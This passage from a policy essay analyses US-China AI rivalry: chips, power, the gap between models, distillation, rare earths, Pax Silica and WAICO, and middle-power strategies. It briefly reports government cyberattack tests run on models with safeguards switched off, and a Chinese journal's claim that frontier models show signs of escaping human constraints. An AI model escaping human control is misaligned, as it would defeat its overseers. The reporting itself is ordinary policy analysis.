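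China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which partly makes up for its inefficient chips. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, ten million of them would need 21 gigawatts, less than 1 percent of China's generating capacity. American developers often wait years for a grid connection. Zhou Li (2026), in a Chinese essay on AI and world order, argues that the industry's main shortage has shifted from chips to power. That view suits Beijing, but on Epoch AI's figures China's main shortage is still chips, which cheap power can't supply.

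China can use AI in its factories, which installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. If Ding is right that the country that uses a general-purpose technology most widely gains the most from it, this could matter more than having the best model. China also educates many of the people it needs for AI. A 2025 Hoover Institution study found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked abroad.

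DeepSeek is also relying more on Huawei. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a planned site with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips. At half an H100 each, that is about 80,000 H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as Horinger has. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's 950 chips already carried substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*). Running a model is easier than training one, though. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

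China's most underrated strength may be its number of capable AI developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American frontier developers and dozens of strong Chinese firms. Several of the best Chinese firms publish their models' parameters, so other companies can quickly use their advances, and American sanctions on a single developer achieve little.

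### The gap between the best models

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The group combines results from many benchmarks into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match an American model's score. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, used a similar approach and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026.

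Such figures depend on how the lag is measured, and the method is rarely mentioned. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in October. China is nine months behind if we count from the January model, but only three if we count from the July model. A line fitted to the two American scores reaches 105 in April, which makes the lag six months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes all three methods and prefers the fitted line, which seems right.

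On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who concluded that China had caught up.

Kimi K3 still trailed the strongest American models in cyberattack skills. British and American government testers gave it 41 known flaws in software that powers the Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so in 20 cases on average (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated break-in of 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not get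 those results. But foreign power companies had the least to fall back on in this area when Washington cut off Mythos 5.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Percentage gaps understate how far behind the follower is when scores approach the maximum. A model that scores 92 out of 100 is only three points behind one that scores 95, but it makes 60 percent more mistakes.

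Seven months is the best-supported single estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models, though the gap in late 2026 may well be shorter for everyday work. The Decoder cites a British estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten in early 2025. All of these comparisons use released models, so they miss any that American developers haven't released.

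China is the second power in models by any of these measures, since no developer outside the United States and China comes as close. Its claim is much weaker in hardware. China's compute is already below the usual range for Lind's great powers, and Huawei makes so few chips that China will probably fall further behind unless Chinese firms can import or rent more foreign ones.

### Learning from the leader's answers

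Chinese developers may have kept close to American models partly by distilling them. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This gives the developer worked examples that would otherwise take expensive experts or a lot of trial and error to produce. Developers routinely distill their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models this way to build competitors.

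In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April the White House accused mainly Chinese entities of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's foreign ministry called the charge groundless. DeepSeek had earlier said that its training data included web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models, but denied collecting those answers on purpose.

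It is hard to deny that Chinese developers use the output of American models to train their own. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It is less clear how much the practice contributes to Chinese models. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges ran to 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. Distillation can't replace that first stage of training, but it could help a lot with the later stage, when a model learns to reason and use tools.

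Better evidence comes from a delay at Z.ai. The company missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5 partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, a source told Reuters in a report carried by The Business Times. One anonymous source is weak evidence, and Z.ai was also short of chips. It released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week.

### Rare earths as a bargaining weapon

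Chinese companies depend on American chips, but in 2025 Beijing used American factories' dependence on Chinese rare earths as leverage. On 4 April, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. By May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had stopped production at a Chicago car plant for a week. The United States cut its new tariffs on China from 145 to 30 percent under a truce that month. In July it lifted limits on chip-design software and agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the chip sales were needed to restart shipments of Chinese materials.

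The second round went further, starting in late September when Washington extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China answered on 9 October with rules that would have covered foreign-made goods containing even traces of its rare earths, and said it would review uses in advanced chips case by case. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. On 30 October he and Xi met in South Korea, and each side suspended its newest controls for a year, though China's April licensing requirements stayed in place.

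China gave up a small export trade for a few weeks and won concessions worth far more, which is almost exactly Hirschman's influence effect. The episode also shows that Washington can't simply dictate terms, which is one of the conditions for a two-power order. But such leverage weakens with use. In July 2025 the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, America's main rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The threat also didn't prevent the American rule of November 2026 on Chinese use of advanced chips abroad.

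### How Chinese officials describe the aim

Official Chinese texts don't mention becoming a second pole. In a speech on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping compared AI to a fine horse that should run fast and steadily, and a Xinhua commentary the next day added that a horse without reins might run wild. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for the use of AI but no date for superintelligence. Under the plan, AI agents and devices should reach 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

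An essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, was blunter about the danger. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in November that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI could develop unintended goals during an intelligence explosion, and that it might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (LessWrong, November 2026). The essay also attacks unnamed countries for repeated export controls and for forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. It presents the main divide as one between rich and developing countries, with China speaking for the developing ones. This leaves out that China is the only country close to the American frontier.

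A follow-up on the journal's website recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disease monitoring, and calls for AI to always stay under human control. On 3 November the planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards that cover a system's whole life, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026).

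These texts are partly meant to win over foreign governments, and a state that wanted to race would be unlikely to announce it in *Qiushi*. But officials also learn from party journals what they can safely say and fund. Zhou Li's essay shows the other side of official opinion. It expresses pride that the gap is narrowing and lists many benchmarks on which Chinese models rank first.

### What would widen or close the gap

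US chip licences could change the balance faster than Huawei can. CFR, the think tank that published Segal's essay, considers a scenario in which the United States sells China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in a year. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so those chips would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's whole output for 2026. The rule on overseas data centres, which took effect on 19 November, works in the opposite direction. Moonshot expects that losing all its foreign compute would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to 12 or more. Its newest model would then be at least six months old on average, instead of three, which by itself would add at least three months to the gap.

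More Chinese memory would help Huawei less than it seems. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in compute per unit of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives Nvidia a 99-fold advantage in total compute, so Huawei would still have only about 1 percent of Nvidia's compute if it relied on Chinese memory alone. Huawei's plan to stack circuits vertically could change this, but only from 2030. Chinese machines for printing the densest circuits are also unlikely before then.

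The gap could also close because American developers slow down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China can do with its own compute, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, spying and the use of American models. If American developers slowed down to work on safety, what China gets from the United States would gradually run out, because there would be fewer new answers to copy. China would then catch up only as fast as its own resources allowed. Better protection against distillation would therefore make a slowdown less risky for Washington. They single out distillation because it looks easier to fix than the other leaks.

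## Pax Silica, the World AI Cooperation Organization and the states between them

Even if the United States and China are the only poles in AI, the world splits into blocs only if other states stop dealing freely with both. Each power has set up a group that other governments can join. The US State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains, in December 2025, and China followed with the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026. *Pax Silica или WAICO* (Azattyq Asia, 2026) reports that by August, maps of a "new Cold War" were circulating online, with Pax Silica's signatories in blue and WAICO's in red. The documents those states signed require very little of them, so the maps make the division look firmer than it is.

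### What the members have signed

The full Pax Silica Declaration accompanies the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its signatories "encourage" joint work on areas from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models. They "intend" to cooperate more on investment security and will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration is not binding and contains no budget, voting procedure or penalty. Its complaints about overcapacity and dumping are almost certainly aimed at China, though it never names the country.

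Seven countries signed Pax Silica at the start: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Ten of the 25 joined at a summit in June, including the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and Panama (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the initiative but lists the usual criticisms that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

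Pax Silica has little money so far. In July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The first is a system for tracking shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a trial with Panama's ports and customs. Together the three would cost at most $150 million, about what Amazon plans to invest every six hours in 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund but raises questions about how Washington would finance it.

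In November a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the ten signatories: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the text provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

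WAICO has a firmer legal form. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement sets up an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered there, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026), although the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. Ten are African and 12 are Asian, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more states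 that signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania.

The WAICO treaty appears to impose few duties on its members. Kazakhstan published a draft before signing, and Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization* describes its aims as common standards, safe development and a narrower technology gap, for civilian purposes only. According to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026), the official Kazakh summary mentions no commitments on data sharing, access to compute, procurement or controlled technology. Members get a voice in standards and a promise of help with skills.

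| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Members | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | 29 at first, 38 by November 2026 |
| Form | Non-binding declaration | Organisation based on a treaty |
| What members hope to get | Investment, chips, a place in supply chains | A say in standards, training, cheaper AI |
| Declared but not yet done | Shipment tracking beyond the Panama trial; the larger fund | Regular operations |

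China became the first member to ratify the WAICO agreement, on 6 November. Three days later, Xinhua reported, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was still working to get the organisation running. China is also considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, according to The Times of Central Asia. Such limits would weaken WAICO's appeal because Huawei has no chips to spare, which leaves cheap, open models as the main thing China can offer poorer members.

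### Kazakhstan in both

Kazakhstan is the only country that most reports place in both groupings. Qatar has belonged to Pax Silica since January, and a Kazakh ministry said that Qatar also signed the WAICO agreement, according to Kazakhstan Today's *Kazakhstan Becomes Founding Member of Global AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The ministry was probably mistaken, because reporting over the following months still described Kazakhstan as the only country in both.

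Kazakhstan's minister Zhaslan Madiyev signed the Pax Silica text in Washington on 25 June and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. In the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026), he says the country wants to process minerals, build data centres and make components at home rather than only supply raw materials.

Both powers already have money at stake in Kazakhstan. Earlier in 2026 the country signed an investment deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, to build a "data center valley". Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The $10 billion is a ceiling for a project that will take years, while the $2.8 billion is what local officials say arrived in one year. At that pace,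 Chinese investment would pass $10 billion in less than four years.

Washington objected to the double membership in August. Reuters obtained an undated draft letter from the State Department to the 35 countries that had signed the statement on access to AI. The draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and asked governments to make a "conscious choice", according to Yelgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Have to Choose Between US and Chinese AI Initiatives*. An American official told Reuters that partners "can't have it both ways", according to bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026). *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan pushed back, as did Uzbekistan, which has signed the WAICO agreement and also wants American technology.

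By late October the State Department was saying much the same in public, telling the Associated Press that countries could not be trusted partners while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that advance "a competing vision for super intelligence". The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that China and the United States should use their respective strengths rather than guard against each other, and that AI should not belong to major countries.

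There is no public sign that Washington has forced Kazakhstan, or any other government, to leave WAICO. Both sides could use the word "substantively" to avoid a break, since a member that attends meetings but signs nothing further could say that it isn't really engaged. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, also said in January that minerals are less sensitive than chipmaking, and Kazakhstan mostly offers minerals and energy. Kazakhstan's absence from the San Francisco Declaration could be an unannounced penalty, but more than half of Pax Silica's members didn't sign it either.

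Kazakhstan has some leverage. It mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of what American power reactors bought, The Times of Central Asia reports. Reactors produce a little under a fifth of US electricity, so roughly 5 percent of all US electricity depends on Kazakh uranium. A supply cutoff would take time to have an effect, because reactors refuel only every 18 to 24 months and utilities keep stocks. A planned gallium plant would produce 15 tonnes a year, about 2 percent of world output, and the Japanese company Mitsubishi has already signed up for long-term supply.

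Washington can act much faster, because Nvidia needs an American licence to send its best chips to Kazakhstan. If the State Department did make Kazakhstan choose between Pax Silica and WAICO, Kazakhstan would lose almost no benefits by leaving WAICO. The main risk would be offending China, its neighbour and largest trading partner. Kazakhstan would probably try to leave the organisation and keep the trade, so even then it might not have to choose between the United States and China.

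### How chip policy came to sort countries

For governments that want chips, American export licences matter much more than a declaration. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a "diffusion rule" that sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 close partners, such as Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan | Almost unlimited |
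| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Singapore, Poland, the UAE and Kazakhstan | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, with room for more through vetted companies and government agreements |
| 3 | China, Russia and others under US arms embargoes | Almost none |

Under the rule, a country the size of India would have had a basic allowance of 50,000 chips, a quarter of the number xAI had in a single data centre in spring 2025. The Trump administration announced that May that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply, and complained that it reduced dozens of countries to second-class status.

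On the same day, the Commerce Department warned companies about Huawei's Ascend chips. It first said that using them anywhere in the world risked breaking American export law, then softened the wording. A week later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Ascend chips for a national AI system. The minister's office withdrew the statement within about a day. Nobody has shown that Washington demanded this, but the withdrawal suggests that a government can see even a small Chinese order as risky.

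The Gulf states did far better from bargaining than they would have under the diffusion rule's tiers. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest for American companies building there. G42's share would be 100,000 chips a year, twice the rule's basic allowance for the whole country through 2027. Deliveries lagged behind the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company.

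To get this access, G42 had first turned away from Chinese suppliers. Its chief executive told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it four months later. This is the clearest case so far of a choice between the US and China, though a company made it and the UAE as a whole still trades heavily with China. Washington has since also tied chips to military cooperation. A 2026 headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East linked a relaxation of chip curbs for the UAE to the country's support in the Iran conflict.

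In July 2025 Trump also ordered a programme to export complete American AI systems. Groups of companies offer chips, cloud services, models and applications as one package, and federal agencies can help with loans and diplomacy. The package saves a government with few engineers a lot of work, but it also makes it harder to change suppliers, because the other layers may depend on the one the buyer wants to replace. The June 2026 order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models gave such buyers a good reason to ask which layers the US government could switch off.

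With the tiers gone, exports to third countries again came under rules from October 2023. Those rules require a licence to send advanced chips to more than 40 countries, including Kazakhstan, Vietnam and much of the Middle East, and to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate. Since January 2026, the department has considered applications to sell China chips up to about the strength of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and a seller may ship China no more than half as much of a product as it sells to American customers. Sellers still may not export stronger chips to China, and the November 2026 rule restricts Chinese use of American chips abroad.

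Washington has therefore largely replaced a published table with separate bargains. This favours countries that have something it wants, such as Gulf money or Kazakh uranium. Other governments find it harder to plan because they can no longer look up their allowance. The signatories of the San Francisco declaration against leaks of sensitive technology show how far the sorting has changed. Of the nine countries that joined the United States, five (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) had been in the second tier. Germany didn't sign, and neither did the Netherlands, which makes every extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, though both had been in the first tier and belong to Pax Silica.

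### How far these resemble Cold War blocs

| | Cold War blocs | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military commitment | Members promised to defend one another | None, though many members have separate treaties with Washington | None |
| Exclusivity | No state belonged to both alliances | Washington asks for it but has not enforced it | None; China invites everyone |
| Trade with the other side | Small and tightly controlled | Very large, except in the most advanced technology | Very large |
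| Cost of leaving | In the East, possible invasion | Perhaps worse access to chips and investment | Probably only China's displeasure |

The military comparison is the weakest. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance whose troops helped the Kazakh government put down unrest in January 2022. Pakistan and Brazil helped found WAICO, and the United States designates both as major non-NATO allies. Iran signed the WAICO agreement during its war with the United States, but WAICO is a civilian AI organisation and gives Iran no claim to Chinese protection.

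Trade across the divide is also much larger than it was during the Cold War. The Soviet Union accounted for about 1 percent of US goods trade in 1979, a good year for trade between the two countries. China accounted for about 11 percent in 2024, though tariffs have since reduced its share. China is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore, four of the six countries that founded Pax Silica with the United States. During the Cold War, Western governments ran a joint committee, CoCom, that kept lists of goods too sensitive to sell to communist countries. American chip controls resemble those lists much more than NATO, and the new working groups could become more like CoCom too.

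The consequences of leaving Pax Silica are harder to judge. The Soviet Union sent troops into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, while France left NATO's military command in 1966 and remained an ally. A government that left Pax Silica would break no law, and its chips would keep working. But the world's compute has roughly tripled every year. If that growth continued, the share held by a country that could buy no more chips would fall to about a third of its starting level after one year and a ninth after two. This would hurt a country building data centres to sell computing abroad far more than one that mainly uses AI in its offices.

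Pax Silica is only partly a bloc, meaning a group of states that rely on one pole and accept limits on dealing with the other. Most of its members rely on American chips, and some avoid Chinese ones, but they trade with China in nearly everything else and can freely use Chinese open-weight models. WAICO's members do not yet rely on China for AI in a comparable way, and they accept no limits on dealing with the United States. This is closer to Michael Beckley's picture of one consolidated American sphere surrounded by contested space than to two blocs, though the American sphere is much looser in AI than in defence.

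### Whether swing states gain influence

Some theorists expect states in the middle to benefit from the rivalry. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, studies "technological swing states", middle powers with real technical capacity and enough freedom to deal with both sides. Tran argues that because even developers don't fully understand how their models reach an answer, the great powers cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises. A third country with trusted institutions could gain influence over both powers by auditing and certifying systems and translating between rival sets of rules. Tran finds three strategies in South Korea, Singapore and India: delaying commitments, siding with one power on only some issues, and helping to write common norms.

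All three countries joined Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, and no report lists any of them as a member of WAICO. This is weak support for the theory. They still trade with China, so their behaviour is compatible with siding on selected matters, but so is almost any behaviour short of complete obedience. A stronger test is whether such states get better terms from either power or settle any issue between the two.

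There is little sign that the states between the two blocs are settling anything between the United States and China. Singapore came closest in 2025, when it brought together researchers from both countries and elsewhere who agreed on priorities for AI safety research, but their agreement bound no government. A broker is most powerful when the two sides can reach each other only through it. Washington and Beijing can talk directly, as Trump and Xi did when they suspended their newest export controls in October 2025. Tran acknowledges that the rivals remain directly linked through trade and standards bodies, which seems to leave a broker with less to do than the theory requires.

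Examples of states getting better terms are easier to find. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by ABC News, argues that "swing countries" gain power because Beijing has to court third countries to build a coalition, while Washington already has a network of allies. Kazakhstan fits this simpler argument, although its strength is minerals, not the technical expertise that Tran's theory requires. Non-aligned India bargained in a similar way in the 1950s, getting one steel plant each from the Soviet Union, West Germany and Britain.

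The UAE has won more chips than Kazakhstan, but it did so after its main AI company moved towards the American side. A swing state's influence may therefore be greatest just before it commits to one side. That influence also depends on having an alternative supplier. American negotiators know that a government can credibly threaten to switch to Chinese open-weight models, but not to Huawei chips, which it can't yet buy in quantity.

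## How middle powers try to avoid dependence

Swing states can bargain over who supplies their AI, but they still need a supplier. *The AI Divide*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), argues that middle powers can no longer catch up by adopting a new technology gradually, as latecomers usually have. It warns that much of the world could fall into "technological vassalage".

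### Why catching up may be harder this time

Winter-Levy and Leicht point out that countries owned the steam engines and power stations they bought, but own nothing when they use AI over the internet. The leaders' advantage also compounds, because revenue from better models pays for more compute. A country without frontier AI still faces its harms, such as AI-assisted hackers and foreign competitors that need fewer workers.

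The point about ownership doesn't apply to open-weight models. The argument that the leaders' advantage reinforces itself is harder to dismiss. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere build their own models, but Winter-Levy and Leicht see no sign that the gap to the leaders is narrowing. But China also started behind and has stayed within months of the American developers, so a country with enough money, engineers and chips can follow the leaders. Winter-Levy and Leicht put the American and Chinese share of the world's compute at 90 percent. Epoch AI's later count by destination puts it at about 82 percent, which leaves other countries with about 18 percent instead of 10, although American companies own a good part of that.

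The essay describes three ways to keep access to frontier AI. A country can ally closely with one power, as Britain has with the United States. It can hedge between the United States and China, as Malaysia does, or try to build frontier systems itself, as France says it is doing. Allying with one power is the cheapest option, but in December 2025 Washington reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain over British food safety standards. Winter-Levy and Leicht concede that the right choice depends above all on how much better frontier systems are than the next best ones.

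### Four possible worlds

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes four scenarios. The scenarios combine fast or slow progress at the frontier with a high or low "frontier premium", meaning how much better the leading models are than those anyone can get cheaply or for free.

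The two variables are partly linked. If progress comes from ever more compute, it will probably be fast and also favour whoever has the most compute. Speed matters even if the lag stays the same. If the best models' ability at some task doubles every year, a country that is always seven months behind works with models about two-thirds as capable as the best. If it doubles every four months, the country's models are less than a third as capable.

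In **Chokepoint World**, AI progresses quickly and there is a large gap between the leading developers and the rest. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't copy, partly because developers have learned to prevent distillation. The American lead over China grows, and Washington is able to restrict access to its best models and has reason to do so. American developers and their government benefit most. Middle powers do badly unless they have something the United States needs, so some of them do best by finding a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off.

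The names of the other three scenarios suggest which of the remaining combinations each one describes. **Tiered Access** presumably combines slow progress with a large gap. The owners of the best models could still ration them, so favoured allies would gain and states outside the top tier would lose. But a slow-moving frontier is easier to reach, so a national or shared model would have its best chance in this scenario. Long-term access contracts would also make sense.

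**Transform or Die** seems to describe fast progress with a small gap. Powerful AI would be cheap for everyone, including criminals and foreign competitors, and countries that reorganised quickly would gain at the expense of those that didn't. Leicht argued for flexibility in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed. In Leicht's illustrative example, a government that makes dismissals harder might hold unemployment at 5 percent for a year or two, until its firms fail and unemployment jumps to 15 percent. Rapid reorganisation would also hurt some people, whom Leicht would support with corporate income tax revenue.

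**Adopt for Advantage** would combine slow progress with a small gap, the most comfortable combination for middle powers. Developers couldn't charge much for models with good, cheap substitutes, and the gains would go to countries that spread AI widely, as Ding's history of earlier technologies suggests. Building a national frontier model would mostly waste money.

The Carnegie researchers look for policies that work in several possible futures, since nobody knows which one will occur. They conclude that chokepoints are valuable in almost every scenario and most valuable in the dangerous ones. Their example is Taiwan's big bet on semiconductors in the early 1980s, which succeeded. But other governments have backed industries that failed, and Chatham House, a British think tank, calls it an open question which companies will hold the positions in the 2030s that TSMC and ASML hold today.

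### Holding a chokepoint: the Netherlands

If any middle power has leverage from a chokepoint, it should be the Netherlands, because ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines would be very hard to copy. The light source alone has more than 450,000 components and hits droplets of tin with a laser 50,000 times a second. The Dutch state helped create ASML in 1984, and subsidies paid for about half of its early research.

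In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan tested this leverage by interviewing former American and Dutch officials about their 2022–2024 negotiations. The United States wanted the Netherlands to stop selling China certain deep ultraviolet machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips. The Dutch had a good commercial reason to refuse, since China bought 45 percent of ASML's machines of this type in 2023.

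At first the Dutch seemed to get something in return. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers' sales to China, a step that officials publicly described as a down payment. The US and Dutch governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, and the Dutch licensing rules of that June still left ASML time to sell. ASML reportedly shipped 21 machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November.

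The interviews suggest a different explanation. Washington would not have imposed its own controls unless it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking, and the two sides had agreed the timetable in advance. When American officials noticed the surge in shipments, they complained, and the Dutch revoked licences in January 2024. Washington had meanwhile claimed authority over some less advanced ASML machines because they contained American parts, however few. The Dutch adopted matching controls in September 2024.

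Washington could have gone further from the start by using the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to foreign goods made with American technology. One former official called the rule a "pistol on the table". Officials held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and none of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

Dylan draws three conditions for leverage from the case. The stronger state must be unable to replace the asset easily. A cutoff must harm the stronger state more than the middle power. The middle power must be able to withstand escalation, at least for a while. The Netherlands clearly meets only the first. ASML's light source comes from San Diego, so the United States could respond to a Dutch embargo with one of its own that stopped ASML's production. It could also retaliate through finance or defence.

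This is strong evidence about ordinary disputes but weaker evidence about a crisis. The Dutch never threatened to withhold their most advanced machines, and former officials may remember being less worried than they were. A government that faced losing access to all frontier AI would also accept more risk than one defending a company's sales.

A superpower can also try to replace a chokepoint. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. Taiwan's risk is that chip production moves abroad. In March 2025, under threat of American tariffs, TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion. Each advanced factory there makes Taiwan a little less essential, but Taiwan can hardly refuse because it depends on the United States for its defence.

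China showed in 2025 how quickly retaliation can work. On 30 September the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company headquartered in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars. Within days Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China, where the company finished most of its chips, and carmakers on several continents warned of stoppages. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

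### Building a national model: France

France has backed Mistral, which raised €1.7 billion (about $2 billion) in September 2025. ASML, Europe's best chokepoint, supplied €1.3 billion of that and became Mistral's largest shareholder, so ASML's profits now help fund Europe's best-known model developer. The full round is less than 1 percent of what Amazon plans to invest in 2026.

Mistral announced a data centre south of Paris with about 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so the site would have the compute of roughly 40,000 H100s, about half that of Huawei's site at Horinger.

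Mistral had still not reached the legal definition of a frontier model by 30 July 2026, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They use the threshold in a Californian law, 10²⁶ operations of training compute, and outside estimates put both Mistral and Cohere below it. France could get past this line. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ of the relevant operations per second at its peak, and training runs typically achieve perhaps 40 percent of that, so the planned site would need

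10²⁶ / (40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 6 million seconds,

or about ten weeks. But leading American developers had passed the same line by early 2025, and they have added far more compute since.

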